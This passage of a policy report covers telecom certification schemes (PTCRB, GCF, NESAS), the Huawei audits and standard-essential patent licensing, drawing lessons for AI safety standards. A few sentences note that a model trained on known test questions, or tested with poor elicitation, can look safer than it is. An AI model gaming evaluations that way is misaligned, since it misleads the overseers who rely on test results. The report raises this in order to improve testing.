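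PTCRB lets laboratories and equipment makers join its working group alongside operators and manufacturers. If the group can't reach consensus, a steering group made up only of operators decides by simple majority. Managers from AT&T and T-Mobile have co-chaired that group, according to PTCRB. Operators therefore make the final decision in PTCRB, while in GCF they shared it with the manufacturers whose phones they were buying.

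Under GCF's system of self-declaration, the manufacturer stated that its phone met the requirements. GCF now accepts results only from recognised laboratories, so a declaration must be based on competent testing. PTCRB also asks manufacturers to make declarations, such as that their documents are accurate and complete, but a laboratory must run the tests and confirm that the phone complies. When a phone also supports GCF's frequency bands, a PTCRB laboratory records which version of GCF's requirements applied.

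PTCRB lets the manufacturer choose the main laboratory for its phone, which gives laboratories a commercial reason to be lenient. Several rules counter this. A laboratory needs ISO accreditation and a licence that CTIA Certification can revoke. If it lacks equipment or capacity, its staff can test elsewhere, but normally for no more than 20% of the test cases, and they must be present throughout. The operators in the steering group can read every phone's full results. Rival manufacturers can't, and the public list gives little more than the model, its technologies and the date of certification.

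A failed test doesn't necessarily rule out a phone. The laboratory has to report whether the phone or the test caused the failure. If the test caused it, the laboratory works with the equipment maker to add an exception or downgrade the test case. If the phone can't meet a requirement, the manufacturer may ask the operators for a waiver, with a signed explanation from the laboratory. The waiver is granted if no operator objects or asks a question within seven days, or if at least one operator approves it, even if others reject it. This rule is lenient, but an operator that objects can presumably still refuse to sell the phone.

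### Retesting after a change

A certificate covers particular versions of a phone's hardware and software, and manufacturers keep changing both. PTCRB's rules require a new certification request for any change to the hardware or to the software that controls the radio and its protocols, and even for recompiling that software unchanged. If a manufacturer adds a new generation of radio technology, such as 5G, the phone must be certified again from the beginning.

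Updates to apps and the operating system don't need a request if the radio software is a separate module and hasn't changed. If the manufacturer builds everything into one package with one version number, even an app update needs a request. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the radio software separate.

A new request doesn't always require new tests. The main laboratory compares the old and new versions and decides what to repeat, using "objective and defensible criteria". If it decides that no test is necessary, it has to justify this in writing. If the same software change affects several models and only the version number needs checking, the manufacturer can check every model itself while the laboratory checks about one in five. If the laboratory finds a discrepancy, it checks every model.

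Software sent over the air must match a certified version bit for bit. Changes to the radio software normally also require a new version number, which the phone reports on request from a network. Operators can therefore see which version a phone is using long after it is sold.

### What gives a certificate force

Certification is legally voluntary, but the CTTL slides describe PTCRB's scheme as "quasi mandatory" because operators in its market expect the certificate. Operators sell many phones themselves, and a manufacturer has to meet their purchasing rules to get its phone into their shops. Some operators also run acceptance tests, which Genoud calls private certification, based on their own network settings. GCF certified 674 devices from 106 manufacturers in 2025.

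PTCRB also enforces its rules through the identity codes that CTIA Certification issues for its devices. Unlike the GSMA, CTIA Certification ties these codes to testing. It reserves a code for only 120 days and revokes it if the device has not been certified by then. PTCRB's rules also say that operators will not refuse service to a certified device because of its type. Operators may refuse devices on an "uncertified list", which covers phones that received their identity numbers before PTCRB began testing in June 1997.

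An operator that suspects a manufacturer of breaking the rules, for example by changing a certified phone without reporting it, can send the evidence to CTIA Certification. A manufacturer that has broken the rules must stop shipping the phone and correct the problem, and it may lose the certificate. The operators can also put the manufacturer on probation, usually for a year. During that time they may have production samples tested at a laboratory of their choice and at the manufacturer's expense, and a manufacturer that fails can lose access to certification for a set period. This power to test phones from the production line is the scheme's main protection against specially prepared samples, but it is available only after somebody has noticed a problem.

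Enforcement is more automatic for the eSIM, a SIM that can download an operator's subscription. Before a download starts, the chip and the operator's server check each other's digital certificates, which are electronically signed files that prove their identity. In the GSMA's system, these certificates trace back to an authority the GSMA has approved. A chip manufacturer gets a certificate only after meeting the GSMA's compliance requirements, which include an audit of its factory and an evaluation of the chip's security and functions. The manufacturer then uses it to sign a certificate for each chip.

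A chip without a valid certificate can't download a subscription from an operator that relies on this system. The servers refuse it automatically, so nobody has to look up the product on a list or notice that it behaves badly. The method works because the chip is useless without the operators' cooperation. This dependence also gives great power to whoever sets the conditions, and the United States later opened an antitrust inquiry into the eSIM standard. The certificate proves only that the manufacturer qualified, and a manufacturer could still sign a faulty chip.

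### When the test systems were late

A strict requirement can keep good products off the market if nobody can run the tests. European operators had planned to open their second-generation mobile networks, known as GSM, in July 1991. Phones still needed type approval, and the tests for it depended on a complex system simulator that was not ready. The networks were therefore coming into service with almost no phones to use on them.

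In 1992 the authorities and the industry agreed on interim type approval, which required far fewer tests. These were meant to show that a phone worked and would not harm the network, and they left many detailed requirements for later. Manufacturers could start selling handsets that year, and full type approval followed once the test systems could support it. Some early phones therefore reached customers with less testing than planned. But the operators had already paid for their networks, and waiting for the complete tests would have delayed a service whose basic functions engineers could already check.

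PTCRB's current rules deal with the same problem in advance. A new test spends at least 90 days in a provisional category. Before PTCRB makes it fully mandatory, the test must have been validated and commercially available for at least 30 days, and at least one full laboratory must be able to run it. Failing a provisional test apparently doesn't block a certificate, since PTCRB puts waived tests in the same category. If no laboratory can run a mandatory test, the manufacturer can apply for a waiver.

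### The ITU's conformity programme

The ITU also tried to set up its own conformity programme. At its standardisation assembly in Johannesburg in 2008, member states called for work on conformance and interoperability testing and a study of a possible ITU mark, a label for products that met the organisation's standards. The ITU's treaty-level conference in Guadalajara endorsed the programme in 2010. Developing countries were its main supporters. Many imported counterfeit or poor-quality equipment, had few laboratories to test it, and wanted a label that a customs officer or a small operator could trust.

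The United States, several European governments and much of the industry opposed the mark. They argued that manufacturers' declarations and private certification were already sufficient, so another scheme would add cost and delay without improving products. They also feared that governments would require the mark for imports, turning a voluntary label into a trade barrier. The mark also posed a technical difficulty, because many ITU standards contain options or describe general methods and may not give a clear list of tests for a product to pass. Mobile phones, however, follow 3GPP's specifications, for which tests and certificates already existed.

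The ITU postponed a decision on the mark until the rest of the programme had matured. It continued with training, regional test centres and a database where companies could list products that conformed to its standards. Few companies used the database. A large manufacturer already needed GCF or PTCRB certification to sell to major operators, and an entry in the ITU's database would not have replaced it. The countries that wanted the programme had a real problem, but they bought too little equipment to make manufacturers go through another certification process. Buyers with more influence were satisfied with the existing processes.

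### The conditions for a useful test

Conformance testing needs a specification precise enough for a laboratory to derive a pass limit from it. According to Genoud, 3GPP requires its members to design each 6G feature so that writing tests for it is feasible, for base stations as well as phones. Even precise tests need constant maintenance. The change history ETSI published for one 5G radio test specification lists more than 100 changes from the September 2023 plenary alone, many of them corrections or additions for new combinations of frequency bands.

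The product also has to stay the same long enough for the test result to be useful. PTCRB can allow frequent app updates because engineers can separate a phone's apps from its radio software and have good reason to think that changing one won't affect the other. Without that separation, the laboratory would have to reassess the phone after every update, or the certificate would soon be out of date.

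Results have to be repeatable, so that a phone that passes in Beijing also passes in Washington. Engineers achieve this by replacing the live network with a simulator, fixing the temperature and voltage, and running the same code everywhere. The drawback is that the phone only has to work in an artificial network. GCF's field trials partly make up for this by using live networks, but these differ from place to place and change over time, so a problem found in a trial is harder to reproduce.

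Finally, a buyer the manufacturer needs has to insist on certification. Operators insist on it for smartphones because a faulty phone can disturb their networks and bring complaints from their customers. They have been less strict with simpler products. Nielsen told Hill that the first 4G devices, which handled only data and had few features, often went without certification. He expected something similar for fixed 5G receivers in homes, because the manufacturer and the operator could test those between themselves.

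## How is the security of network equipment checked?

Conformance tests alone can't show that a base station is secure. Security also depends on how the equipment responds when an attacker sends it something that no specification describes, and engineers can't list every such attack in advance. The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which the GSMA created in 2019, combines laboratory tests of individual products with an audit of the vendor's processes. The tests can find particular weaknesses, and the audit gives some reason to think that the vendor will avoid or repair those the tests miss. NESAS is the telecom scheme closest to AI safety testing, because an AI model that passes every test on a finite list may also still be unsafe.

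### The process audit

The GSMA sets 21 requirements for a vendor's processes, from design and code review to fixing flaws in equipment already in service. Under GSMA's *NESAS Assessment Methodology for Vendor Development and Product Lifecycle Processes* (2025), the vendor first assesses itself and signs a claim that it meets them. It then sends the auditors its written procedures and explains how they satisfy each requirement. The auditors read these documents in two rounds. Between the rounds they tell the vendor what seems to be missing, and it can ask for four to eight weeks to fill the gaps. After the second round, they typically spend four days at a site where engineers use the processes, interviewing staff and watching them work. A vendor that misses a single requirement fails, but it can make improvements and try again if both fit within three months.

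Auditors check, for example, how the vendor builds its software, which means turning source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The vendor must automate the build and log it, so that it can produce the same binary again from the same source. Otherwise somebody could secretly add code during the build, and a reviewer who had read all the source code would not know about it.

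GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2023) gives auditors guidelines on what evidence to accept. The vendor demonstrates its build tools and its procedure for approving changes to them. The auditors confirm that the vendor uses an automated system, record the system's name, and check that the vendor controls access and documents approvals. The listed checks do not include rebuilding the software and comparing the two binaries, which would test the goal directly.

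For each requirement, the vendor has to show both a written procedure and records of engineers following it, such as test reports or logs. The auditors examine only samples of the records. Under the current guidelines from GSMA (2025), they should choose samples that represent all the evidence, not random ones, and should not reveal the choice to the vendor beforehand. If product lines follow different procedures, the auditors have to cover all of them. If the lines share the same procedures and tools, the auditors and the vendor agree on which lines to examine.

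The 2023 guidelines made an exception for source code changes, requiring auditors to pick some at random and trace each one from the reason for the change through its review. A representative sample can cover more kinds of work than a random sample of the same size, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how often engineers break the rules.

### The laboratory tests

The product tests follow 3GPP's Security Assurance Specifications, which set out security requirements and test cases for network equipment. A general catalogue, TS 33.117, applies to all equipment, and others cover specific types, such as 5G base stations.

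One requirement in the catalogue is that only ports the vendor has documented may respond to requests from outside. Ports are the numbered addresses at which programs on a machine receive traffic. The laboratory runs a scanning tool against every network interface and compares the ports that respond with the vendor's list. This test is about as clear as the power test for a phone. It would catch a maintenance service an engineer had forgotten to switch off, but it would miss a hidden function triggered by a secret message on a documented port.

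Other test cases were less clear. In *NESAS Update*, a presentation for the GSMA, Leadbeater (2023) acknowledged that laboratories and regulators had found gaps and inconsistencies in the specifications. Some test cases used ambiguous or subjective wording, so two competent laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same product. The GSMA and 3GPP were working on corrections. Leadbeater warned that governments might write their own requirements if the industry's were not good enough.

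The laboratory also has to check that the vendor built this particular product with the processes that the auditors approved. Under GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), the vendor must provide evidence of this. The auditors specify in their report what evidence the laboratory should expect, such as the record of one build from start to finish. Without this step, a vendor could show the auditors a careful process but use a different one to build its products.

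### Who chooses the auditor, and what the public sees

The GSMA appoints auditing firms by competitive tender. It lists two, atsec and NCC Group, and the vendor chooses between them. NCC Group (2026) announced in June that it had been reappointed. The vendor also chooses the test laboratory and contracts with it directly. The vendor very probably pays for the process audit as well, since the GSMA says this single audit replaces the many that vendors would otherwise have to "host and fund".

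Vendors can choose between only two auditing firms, which leaves them little room to shop for a lenient one, but the same firm can do several jobs for one vendor. atsec's *Telecommunication Industry* page lists readiness assessments, process audits and product tests. GSMA's *NESAS Results* shows that atsec audited Huawei's processes for base stations in 2023 and completed tests on two of its base stations that December. atsec therefore checked whether Huawei had followed processes that atsec itself had approved. This is efficient, but a different laboratory might have noticed something the auditors had overlooked.

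A process audit is valid for two years. The vendor needs a new one sooner if it changes its processes or suffers a serious security breach that might have affected them. A product result applies to one release of the software, so a new release needs a new evaluation. GSMA's *Network Security Assurance Scheme* (2023) sets no expiry date for the laboratory's report.

Frequent releases make this testing expensive. atsec tested three releases of one Ericsson baseband unit, the part of a base station that processes signals, in less than a year. It did not finish testing the release labelled for the first quarter of 2023 until July, by which time Ericsson had probably issued another. Leadbeater listed the handling of products with frequent releases among the improvements that the GSMA still had to make.

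The GSMA asks for the vendor's permission before it publishes a summary of an audit. The two-page summary of Ericsson's May 2025 audit, from GSMA (2025), lists the auditor, the product lines and the dates, and gives a tick for each of the 21 requirements. The GSMA and the vendor receive the full report, and the vendor can show it to customers. In the GSMA's template for the full report, a vendor can get a "C-", which still counts as compliant, if "version control is not applied in all cases". The public summary would show the same tick for that vendor as for one with a robust system.

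### Who takes part

In 2020, GSMA announced that Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had passed the process audit. By mid-2024, its results page listed nine current audits, three each for Ericsson and Huawei and one each for Nokia, Samsung and the American vendor Mavenir. GSMA (2024) also published a summary for ZTE, which auditors visited that May. The firm atsec carried out all of these audits.

GSMA lists 58 product evaluations between January 2020 and May 2024:

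| Vendor | Product evaluations |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 27 |
| ZTE | 16 |
| Ericsson | 8 |
| Nokia | 6 |
| Samsung | 1 |

The two Chinese vendors account for about three-quarters of the total. They needed outside evidence more than Ericsson did, because several governments were restricting their sales on security grounds, so their larger share doesn't mean their equipment is safer. In early 2021, a research institute under China's industry ministry tested seven functions of ZTE's core network. By May, Palindrome Technologies, an American laboratory, had tested the same versions of those functions. One evaluation is supposed to be enough for every customer, but ZTE presumably expected some customers to distrust a Chinese laboratory.

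Vendors were still using the scheme in 2026. atsec, only one of the laboratories, lists five evaluations from December 2024 to May 2026, the latest for Huawei's network management software. The GSMA's tables include only vendors and products that passed, so outsiders can't calculate how often vendors fail.

### What a pass meant for Huawei

Huawei passed its process audit soon after a much longer review had found serious faults in its engineering. Since 2010, the company had owned and paid for an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British market. An oversight board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on the centre's work every year. In 2019, the board could give "only limited assurance" about the Huawei equipment in British networks and found "no material progress" on the previous year's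 problems, as Commsrisk's *Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia Pass GSMA Security Audit* recounts.

Most of the board's criticism concerned ordinary software engineering. In one product, the centre found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so fixing one copy would have left the others unchanged. Programmers were still using functions that copy data without checking whether it fits into the memory set aside for it, a well-known source of security flaws. The centre had long struggled to confirm that the source code it read was the code running in British networks. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

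The two reviews differed in almost every respect. The table describes the process audit under the current rules, but Huawei's 2020 audit took place under the scheme's first release.

| | NESAS process audit | British evaluation centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development processes for selected product lines | Products for British networks and the engineering behind them |
| Depth | Documents, interviews and samples, with about four days on site | Continuous work by a permanent staff |
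| Access | Procedures and sampled records | Source code and equipment |
| Question | Does the vendor meet each common requirement? | Can Britain manage the risk from this equipment? |
| Published result | A short summary, with the vendor's permission | A detailed annual report |

Both verdicts could be correct. The GSMA gave few details of the 2020 audit, and the auditors may have looked at different products or newer versions. Huawei might also have improved in the meantime, since it had promised to spend $2 billion on reforming its software engineering. But the oversight board's next report, published in October 2020 and covering the centre's work in 2019, found only minor improvements. Huawei was still failing to follow its own rules for secure coding.

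A process audit could easily miss a failure of this kind. Under the guidelines, auditors look at examples and check that coding rules exist, that developers have access to them and that somebody reviews new code. The staff in Banbury, by contrast, could search the code itself and count violations. A NESAS pass is therefore good evidence that a vendor has sensible procedures and can produce examples of their use, but weak evidence about the millions of lines of code the auditors never see.

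### Criticisms and replies

The GSMA calls NESAS a baseline. Vendors write the process requirements with operators, auditors and laboratories, so they help decide what they will have to pass. The methodology also discourages auditors from demanding evidence that would take much more effort than common industry practice. This keeps the scheme affordable but ties it to what vendors already do. The GSMA answers that operators and governments can add their own requirements to the shared minimum.

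Payment by the vendor is a weakness, but it need not soften the findings. Huawei paid for the British centre, whose findings were harsh. Control over the findings probably mattered more. In Britain, a board chaired by a government official published its criticism. In NESAS, the auditors and the vendor must agree that the draft report reflects what the auditors found, and the vendor signs it. As safeguards, the GSMA chooses the auditing firms itself and requires them to be independent of the vendor. Test laboratories in its scheme need ISO accreditation.

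In 2020, Commsrisk drew attention to the GSMA's finances. Huawei was one of the GSMA's major sponsors, and the association had just cut a fifth of its staff after its main trade show, the source of most of its revenue, was cancelled. The GSMA had a conflict of interest because it had good reason to want every large vendor to pass, though Commsrisk offered no evidence that this had changed a result. Under the 2023 rules, the GSMA didn't assess or interpret the audit reports it received, so it had no part in the verdict but also didn't check the quality of the auditors' work. The 2025 methodology adds a review of whether the auditors followed the prescribed process.

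Commsrisk also objected that vendors could decide whether customers saw the laboratory's results. The GSMA leaves it to operators to ask for the report before they buy. Leadbeater urged operators to make participation in NESAS a condition of purchase, which suggests many had not yet done so.

NESAS does not test a supplier's loyalty. A vendor that passes every test may still be subject to a government that can order it to cooperate, and it can release a harmful update after the laboratory has finished testing. The GSMA accepts that nobody can guarantee that equipment has no backdoors, and it does not offer NESAS as a substitute for national requirements.

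### How governments use the scheme

The GSMA's version of NESAS does not certify vendors or products, but a government that wants certificates can add a certification body and keep the rest of the scheme. Germany did this in 2022, when its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) opened a national NESAS certification scheme. German law requires operators of public 5G networks to use certified products for critical components.

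Germany assesses trust in the supplier separately from the security of the equipment. The interior ministry can prohibit critical components from a manufacturer it considers untrustworthy, regardless of the laboratory results. In July 2024, the German operators agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network.

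The European Union has moved more slowly. The European Commission asked its cybersecurity agency for a 5G certification scheme in 2021, and by October 2023 NESAS was a candidate for it. Because the EU scheme would refer to ETSI's publications, not the GSMA's, the GSMA planned to publish its specifications through ETSI. In 2025 it also separated the specifications from its own scheme, which makes it easier for a public authority to run a version of NESAS. The Commission had still not adopted a 5G scheme at the start of 2026. That January, it proposed a law that would allow the EU to make mobile operators phase out equipment from high-risk suppliers, even if the equipment is certified.

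Britain asks operators to judge vendors themselves. Under the NCSC's 2022 Vendor Security Assessment, the vendor describes its security practices in a written declaration. The operator then checks the claims against evidence from particular products, arranges tests of the equipment and considers how the vendor has handled past problems. This leaves the judgment to the buyer, who has to use the equipment, but several operators may repeat the same work.

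In July 2020, the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The main reason it gave was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to replace many of its chips and leave the NCSC unable to vouch for the products that followed. Neither the NESAS pass nor the faults found in Banbury decided the outcome.

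## How were patents kept from blocking the standard, and what is the AI equivalent?

A phone can pass every test and still be illegal to sell if its maker uses someone else's patented invention without permission. A standard-essential patent is one that anyone implementing the standard must infringe or license. Mobile standards contain many of them because companies bring their own inventions to 3GPP. *Licensing Standards Essential Patents* (2024) counts 61,831 patent declarations by owners for LTE, the 4G standard. The industry relies on owners' promises to license these patents and, less often, on joint licences. Lawsuits continue despite both, but manufacturers have kept building to the standard.

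### Hold-up and the FRAND promise

A standard can make a patent worth far more than the invention it covers. While 3GPP was choosing its 5G codes in 2016, a patent owner who demanded too much for polar codes risked 3GPP choosing another code. Once polar codes were in the standard, a phone without them could not read the 5G control channel. The owner could then charge phone makers more than the code's technical advantage was worth, because their alternative was to leave the 5G market. Economists call this hold-up. The US Justice Department considered this risk when it reviewed sales of large patent collections, according to National Law Review's *DOJ to Standard Essential Patent Holders*.

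Lawyers and economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. The Department of Justice has argued that hold-up requires several conditions at once, so nobody should presume it. Patent owners complain of the opposite problem, hold-out, in which a manufacturer uses an invention for years and pays only when a court forces it to.

ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP, tries to get patent owners to promise licences while engineers can still choose another method. Its rules (ETSI, 2022) require members to make reasonable efforts to report patents that might be essential to the standard, especially patents on anything they propose themselves, but members don't have to search their own files. When ETSI learns of such a patent, its director-general asks the owner to promise within three months, irrevocably and in writing, to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The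 owner may insist that licensees do the same for their own essential patents. The promise also binds anyone who later buys the patent.

A patent owner can refuse to grant a licence, and ETSI can't compel it to. If the owner refuses before ETSI publishes the standard, ETSI's general assembly looks for a workable alternative. If there is none, work on the standard stops while the director-general asks the owner to reconsider. After publication, members can vote to rewrite the standard so that it no longer needs the patent, but this is a much weaker threat because companies may have sold millions of phones by then.

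ETSI doesn't set prices either. Its *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* page describes licence terms as commercial matters between companies. People also dispute whether a patent owner who has promised FRAND terms can get an injunction, a court order that takes a product off sale. Many academics and officials believe the owner cannot. Mossoff (2023), in *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment*, argues that they are wrong, using ETSI's policy as the test case. Whether injunctions are available affects the price of a licence. In 2026, an English judge found that the threat of injunctions had probably pushed up what Samsung paid Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital, according to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026).

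### Why four prices can cost more than one

Patent owners can together make a standard too expensive even if none of them threatens anybody. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) explains this with a model from the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot. Suppose that four companies each own one patent that every phone needs, and that their royalties per phone add up to *P*. Sales are 1 − *P*, so they fall to zero when the total royalty reaches 1. Nobody has any costs.

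Each owner chooses its royalty *p* to maximise its income, *p*(1 − *P*), taking the other three royalties as given. If it raises *p* slightly, it earns more on the 1 − *P* phones still sold but loses *p* on each lost sale. The gain and the loss balance when *p* = 1 − *P*. All four owners do the same, so the total royalty is *P* = 4(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = 0.80.

A patent pool licenses many owners' patents together. A pool of all four owners would choose *P* to maximise *P*(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = 0.50. The last row of the table shows what happens if one owner stays outside the pool and sets its price separately.

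| Arrangement | Total royalty | Sales | Income of each owner | Income of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate owners | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Pool of four | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Pool of three, one outside | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.037 in the pool, 0.111 outside | 0.22 |

The pool charges less and earns more because it considers how each royalty affects every owner's sales, while separate owners consider only their own income. If one of the four separate owners cut its royalty from 0.20 to 0.10, sales would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Its own income would fall from 0.04 to 0.03, while each other owner's income would rise from 0.04 to 0.06. The group would earn more in total, but no owner makes the cut because it would lose income by doing so.

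The result depends on the patents being complements, so that a phone needs all of them. If they covered four interchangeable methods, a manufacturer would need only one, and competition would push the royalty towards zero. A pool of those patents would raise it to 0.50. Shapiro therefore recommends package licences for complementary patents but not for substitutes. The model leaves out how real companies negotiate and swap licences, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

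### The 3G Patent Platform

The industry tried to apply this idea to 3G. *EC and DOJ Approval of the 3G Patent Platform*, by Ewing, the promoters' American lawyer, describes the problem as the promoters saw it. More than 100 companies probably owned essential patents and more than 150 would make 3G products, so separate negotiations could produce over 15,000 licences. In 2G, one licence had typically taken three people six months. At that rate, negotiating the 3G licences would have taken more than 22,000 person-years.

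Under the 3G Patent Platform, independent evaluators would decide which patents were essential, a standard licence would set the terms and cap the total royalty for all the patents in the scheme, and an administrator would divide that total among the owners. Each licence would remain a contract between one owner and one user, and unlike an ordinary pool, the platform would not bundle the patents or collect the royalties. A manufacturer could start at once under an interim licence and negotiate afterwards. Either side could propose a different deal, but if they failed to agree, the standard licence would apply.

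The Justice Department had two objections to a single platform for all five radio technologies that the ITU had approved for 3G. It thought the technologies still competed, so the platform would have set common royalty terms for substitutes, the case in which Shapiro's model predicts harm. It also feared that manufacturers could use their place in the platform to force down the royalties they would pay. The companies replied that each operator's 2G network already tied it to one technology, and that patent owners would stay away from a scheme that underpaid them.

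The companies conceded both points. Under the arrangement described in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Clears Way for Formation of Wireless Telecommunications Patent Platforms* (2002), each radio technology got its own platform, limited to essential patents. Patent owners governed the platforms, and manufacturers had no say in the rates. The five platforms could share some administration but could not set royalties together or exchange commercially sensitive information. Owners and manufacturers could still make their own deals outside the platforms. The European Commission required much the same, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission clears 3G patent pooling platform*.

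The platform's greater difficulty was getting owners to join. Qualcomm, whose patents were central to 3G, opposed the whole idea, as Design & Reuse's *3G intellectual property licensing strategy comes under fire* reported. The licensing programme that followed for W-CDMA, the main 3G technology in Europe, went ahead without Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia. The table shows why a large owner might stay out. The outsider earns 0.111, almost twice its share of a full pool, because the pool's lower price increases sales and the outsider can charge more. The three members earn 0.037 each, less than they would with no pool.

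### Avanci

Two firms, Via Licensing and Sisvel, started 4G patent pools in 2012, but the largest patent owners still licensed phone makers one by one. Pooling has done better with cars. Avanci, founded in 2016, sells car makers a single licence to many owners' cellular patents. By mid-2020 its 4G pool had 38 owners, including Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm, and 14 car brands as customers, according to Delrahim (2020), who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division. One probable reason is that car makers have few cellular patents to trade. Phone makers often have such patents, so a large owner may gain more by exchanging licences with them than by taking a share of a pool's income.

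In his letter, Delrahim reviewed Avanci's plan for a 5G patent pool and found it unlikely to harm competition. To join, a patent owner needs at least one patent that an independent examiner has found essential. Avanci screens the examiner for conflicts of interest, pays the same fee whatever the examiner decides, and doesn't tell the owner who the examiner is. The examiner doesn't check whether the patent is valid, but a car maker may challenge its validity in court.

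Avanci divides the income among patent owners using a points system. An owner earns points for confirmed patents, up to a limit, and can also earn points through its contributions to 3GPP and its licensing income elsewhere. The limit reduces the incentive to collect confirmed patents just to get a larger share. The car maker pays a flat fee per vehicle, which does not rise as more patents enter the pool. In 2020 the fee was $9 for 3G and $15 for 4G.

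Some of those the department consulted worried about a provision that lets Avanci repay a patent owner's legal costs if the owner sues a car maker and the car maker then buys the pool's licence. Delrahim accepted that this could encourage lawsuits over weak patents, but thought it more likely to solve a real problem, since no owner wants to pay for a case that benefits all the others.

Even this pool was incomplete. Delrahim cites an estimate that Avanci had about half of the declared 3G patent families and 46% of the 4G ones. Tesla also objected to Avanci's 5G offer of $32 per vehicle, and in July 2026 the UK Supreme Court allowed Tesla's claim to proceed. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Tesla v InterDigital & Avanci* says that users of a standard can now ask an English court to review a pool's rate without waiting for a patent owner to sue them. Richter (2026), in *UK Supreme Court hands Tesla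 landmark win in Avanci 5G pool licence*, reports that no court outside China had previously accepted jurisdiction to set a global pool rate.

### Patents that aren't essential

Patent declarations are a poor guide to which patents a manufacturer needs. Goodman and Myers (2005), in *3G Cellular Standards and Patents*, sorted 7,796 declared 3G patents and applications into 887 families of related inventions, and their experts judged only about 21% of the families essential. Delrahim cites a 2020 estimate that about a quarter of the patents declared for 5G were essential, and *Licensing Standards Essential Patents* reports a 2014 study that found very few of the declared LTE patents essential to the radio part of the standard. The exact shares are uncertain because essentiality is partly a matter of judgment, but patent holders declare far more patents than are essential.

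ETSI's rules help to explain why owners report more patents than the standard uses. An owner that fails to report a patent in time breaches its obligations, but one that reports too many faces no obvious penalty. Owners also report patents while the specification is still changing, and the final text may no longer use the invention. ETSI doesn't check whether the standard needs the reported patents, but consultants sell that information. PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025), for example, offers a free summary of its analysis, with the full version available under license.

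### How courts set a price

When two companies can't agree on a FRAND rate, a court may have to set one. Judges mostly either look at what similar companies paid for similar patents, or estimate a reasonable total royalty for the whole standard and give the patent owner its share.

Courts in England, China and Germany ruled on the same licence between Samsung and ZTE within two days in the spring of 2026. The English judge started from ZTE's 2020 licence to Apple, raised the rate because American sanctions had put ZTE under financial pressure at the time, and decided that Samsung owed $392 million. The Munich court assumed, without citing evidence, that royalties for all cellular patents should total 8% of a phone's price. That is $13.60 on an average price of $170, and ZTE's 5.7% share of the patents came to about $0.77 per phone. After several discounts and one surcharge for Samsung's conduct,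 the court set the payment at $640 million, as WilmerHale recounts.

In Optis's case against Apple, two courts in the same country set very different royalties. Optis, an American patent holder, sued in London in 2019 over 4G patents. The High Court set a lump sum of $56.43 million, which the Court of Appeal raised to $502 million, or $0.15 per device, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) calculates that if every patent owner charged on that basis, 4G alone would cost about $40 per device. That is three times the Munich court's total for all cellular patents.

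On 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court set the award aside. It ruled that the Court of Appeal had wrongly relied on a licence between Optis and Google, and that a patent owner isn't entitled to the top of a range of FRAND rates, as Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026) reports. The High Court now has to work out the rate again. Apple sold its phones throughout the dispute, so the FRAND promise kept the standard usable, although neither company knew what the patents would cost.

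To make prices more predictable, the European Commission proposed a regulation in April 2023. It would have created a public register of essential patents, checked a sample of them, and required a non-binding opinion on a fair rate before most lawsuits could proceed. Many manufacturers that use the standards supported it, while large patent owners such as Nokia and Ericsson said it would delay payment and weaken their rights. The European Parliament backed the proposal in 2024, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement with the member states. The Parliament then voted to challenge the withdrawal in court. Judges still develop the rules case by case, and the Munich court has published its own guidelines on FRAND disputes.

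### What could block an AI safety standard

Patents are probably a smaller danger to a shared AI safety standard, provided that it specifies results and not methods. Suppose the standard required a developer to be able to shut down a model within one minute. A patent on one way of doing this would not be essential under ETSI's definition, because the developer could use another. If the standard named one company's monitoring technique, however, every developer would need that company's permission. The standards body could avoid this by asking for a free licence before adopting the technique, while it still had alternatives. A developer could also change methods more easily than a phone maker can, because its model doesn't have to connect to a rival's.

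Trade secrets are harder to deal with than patents. ETSI leaves them out of its patent policy, which works in telecoms because a patent already describes the invention in public. But much of the useful knowledge in AI testing is unpublished. One example is elicitation, the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do in a test. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so an outside laboratory may need the developer's best techniques, which may also help a rival build a better product. A patent owner keeps its patent after licensing it, but a developer can't take back a secret it has disclosed to competitors, so a FRAND promise would offer it little protection.

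Test sets, the collections of questions and tasks that testers give to a model, raise both problems. Their owners often have to keep them secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them. If a standard required four private test sets by name, their owners would be in the same position as the four patent owners in Shapiro's model. A standards body could instead describe what a test set must cover and accept any that qualified. This would limit what the owners could charge, but results from different test sets would be harder to compare.

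The price of a standard's text can also be an obstacle. 3GPP's specifications are free to download, but the International Organization for Standardization sells many of its standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The price is trivial for a large developer, but it makes it harder for independent researchers and journalists to check what a company has promised. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to certain safety standards that form part of EU law. The case for charging readers would be especially weak for an AI safety standard that governments cite in legislation.

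### Pooling methods and incidents

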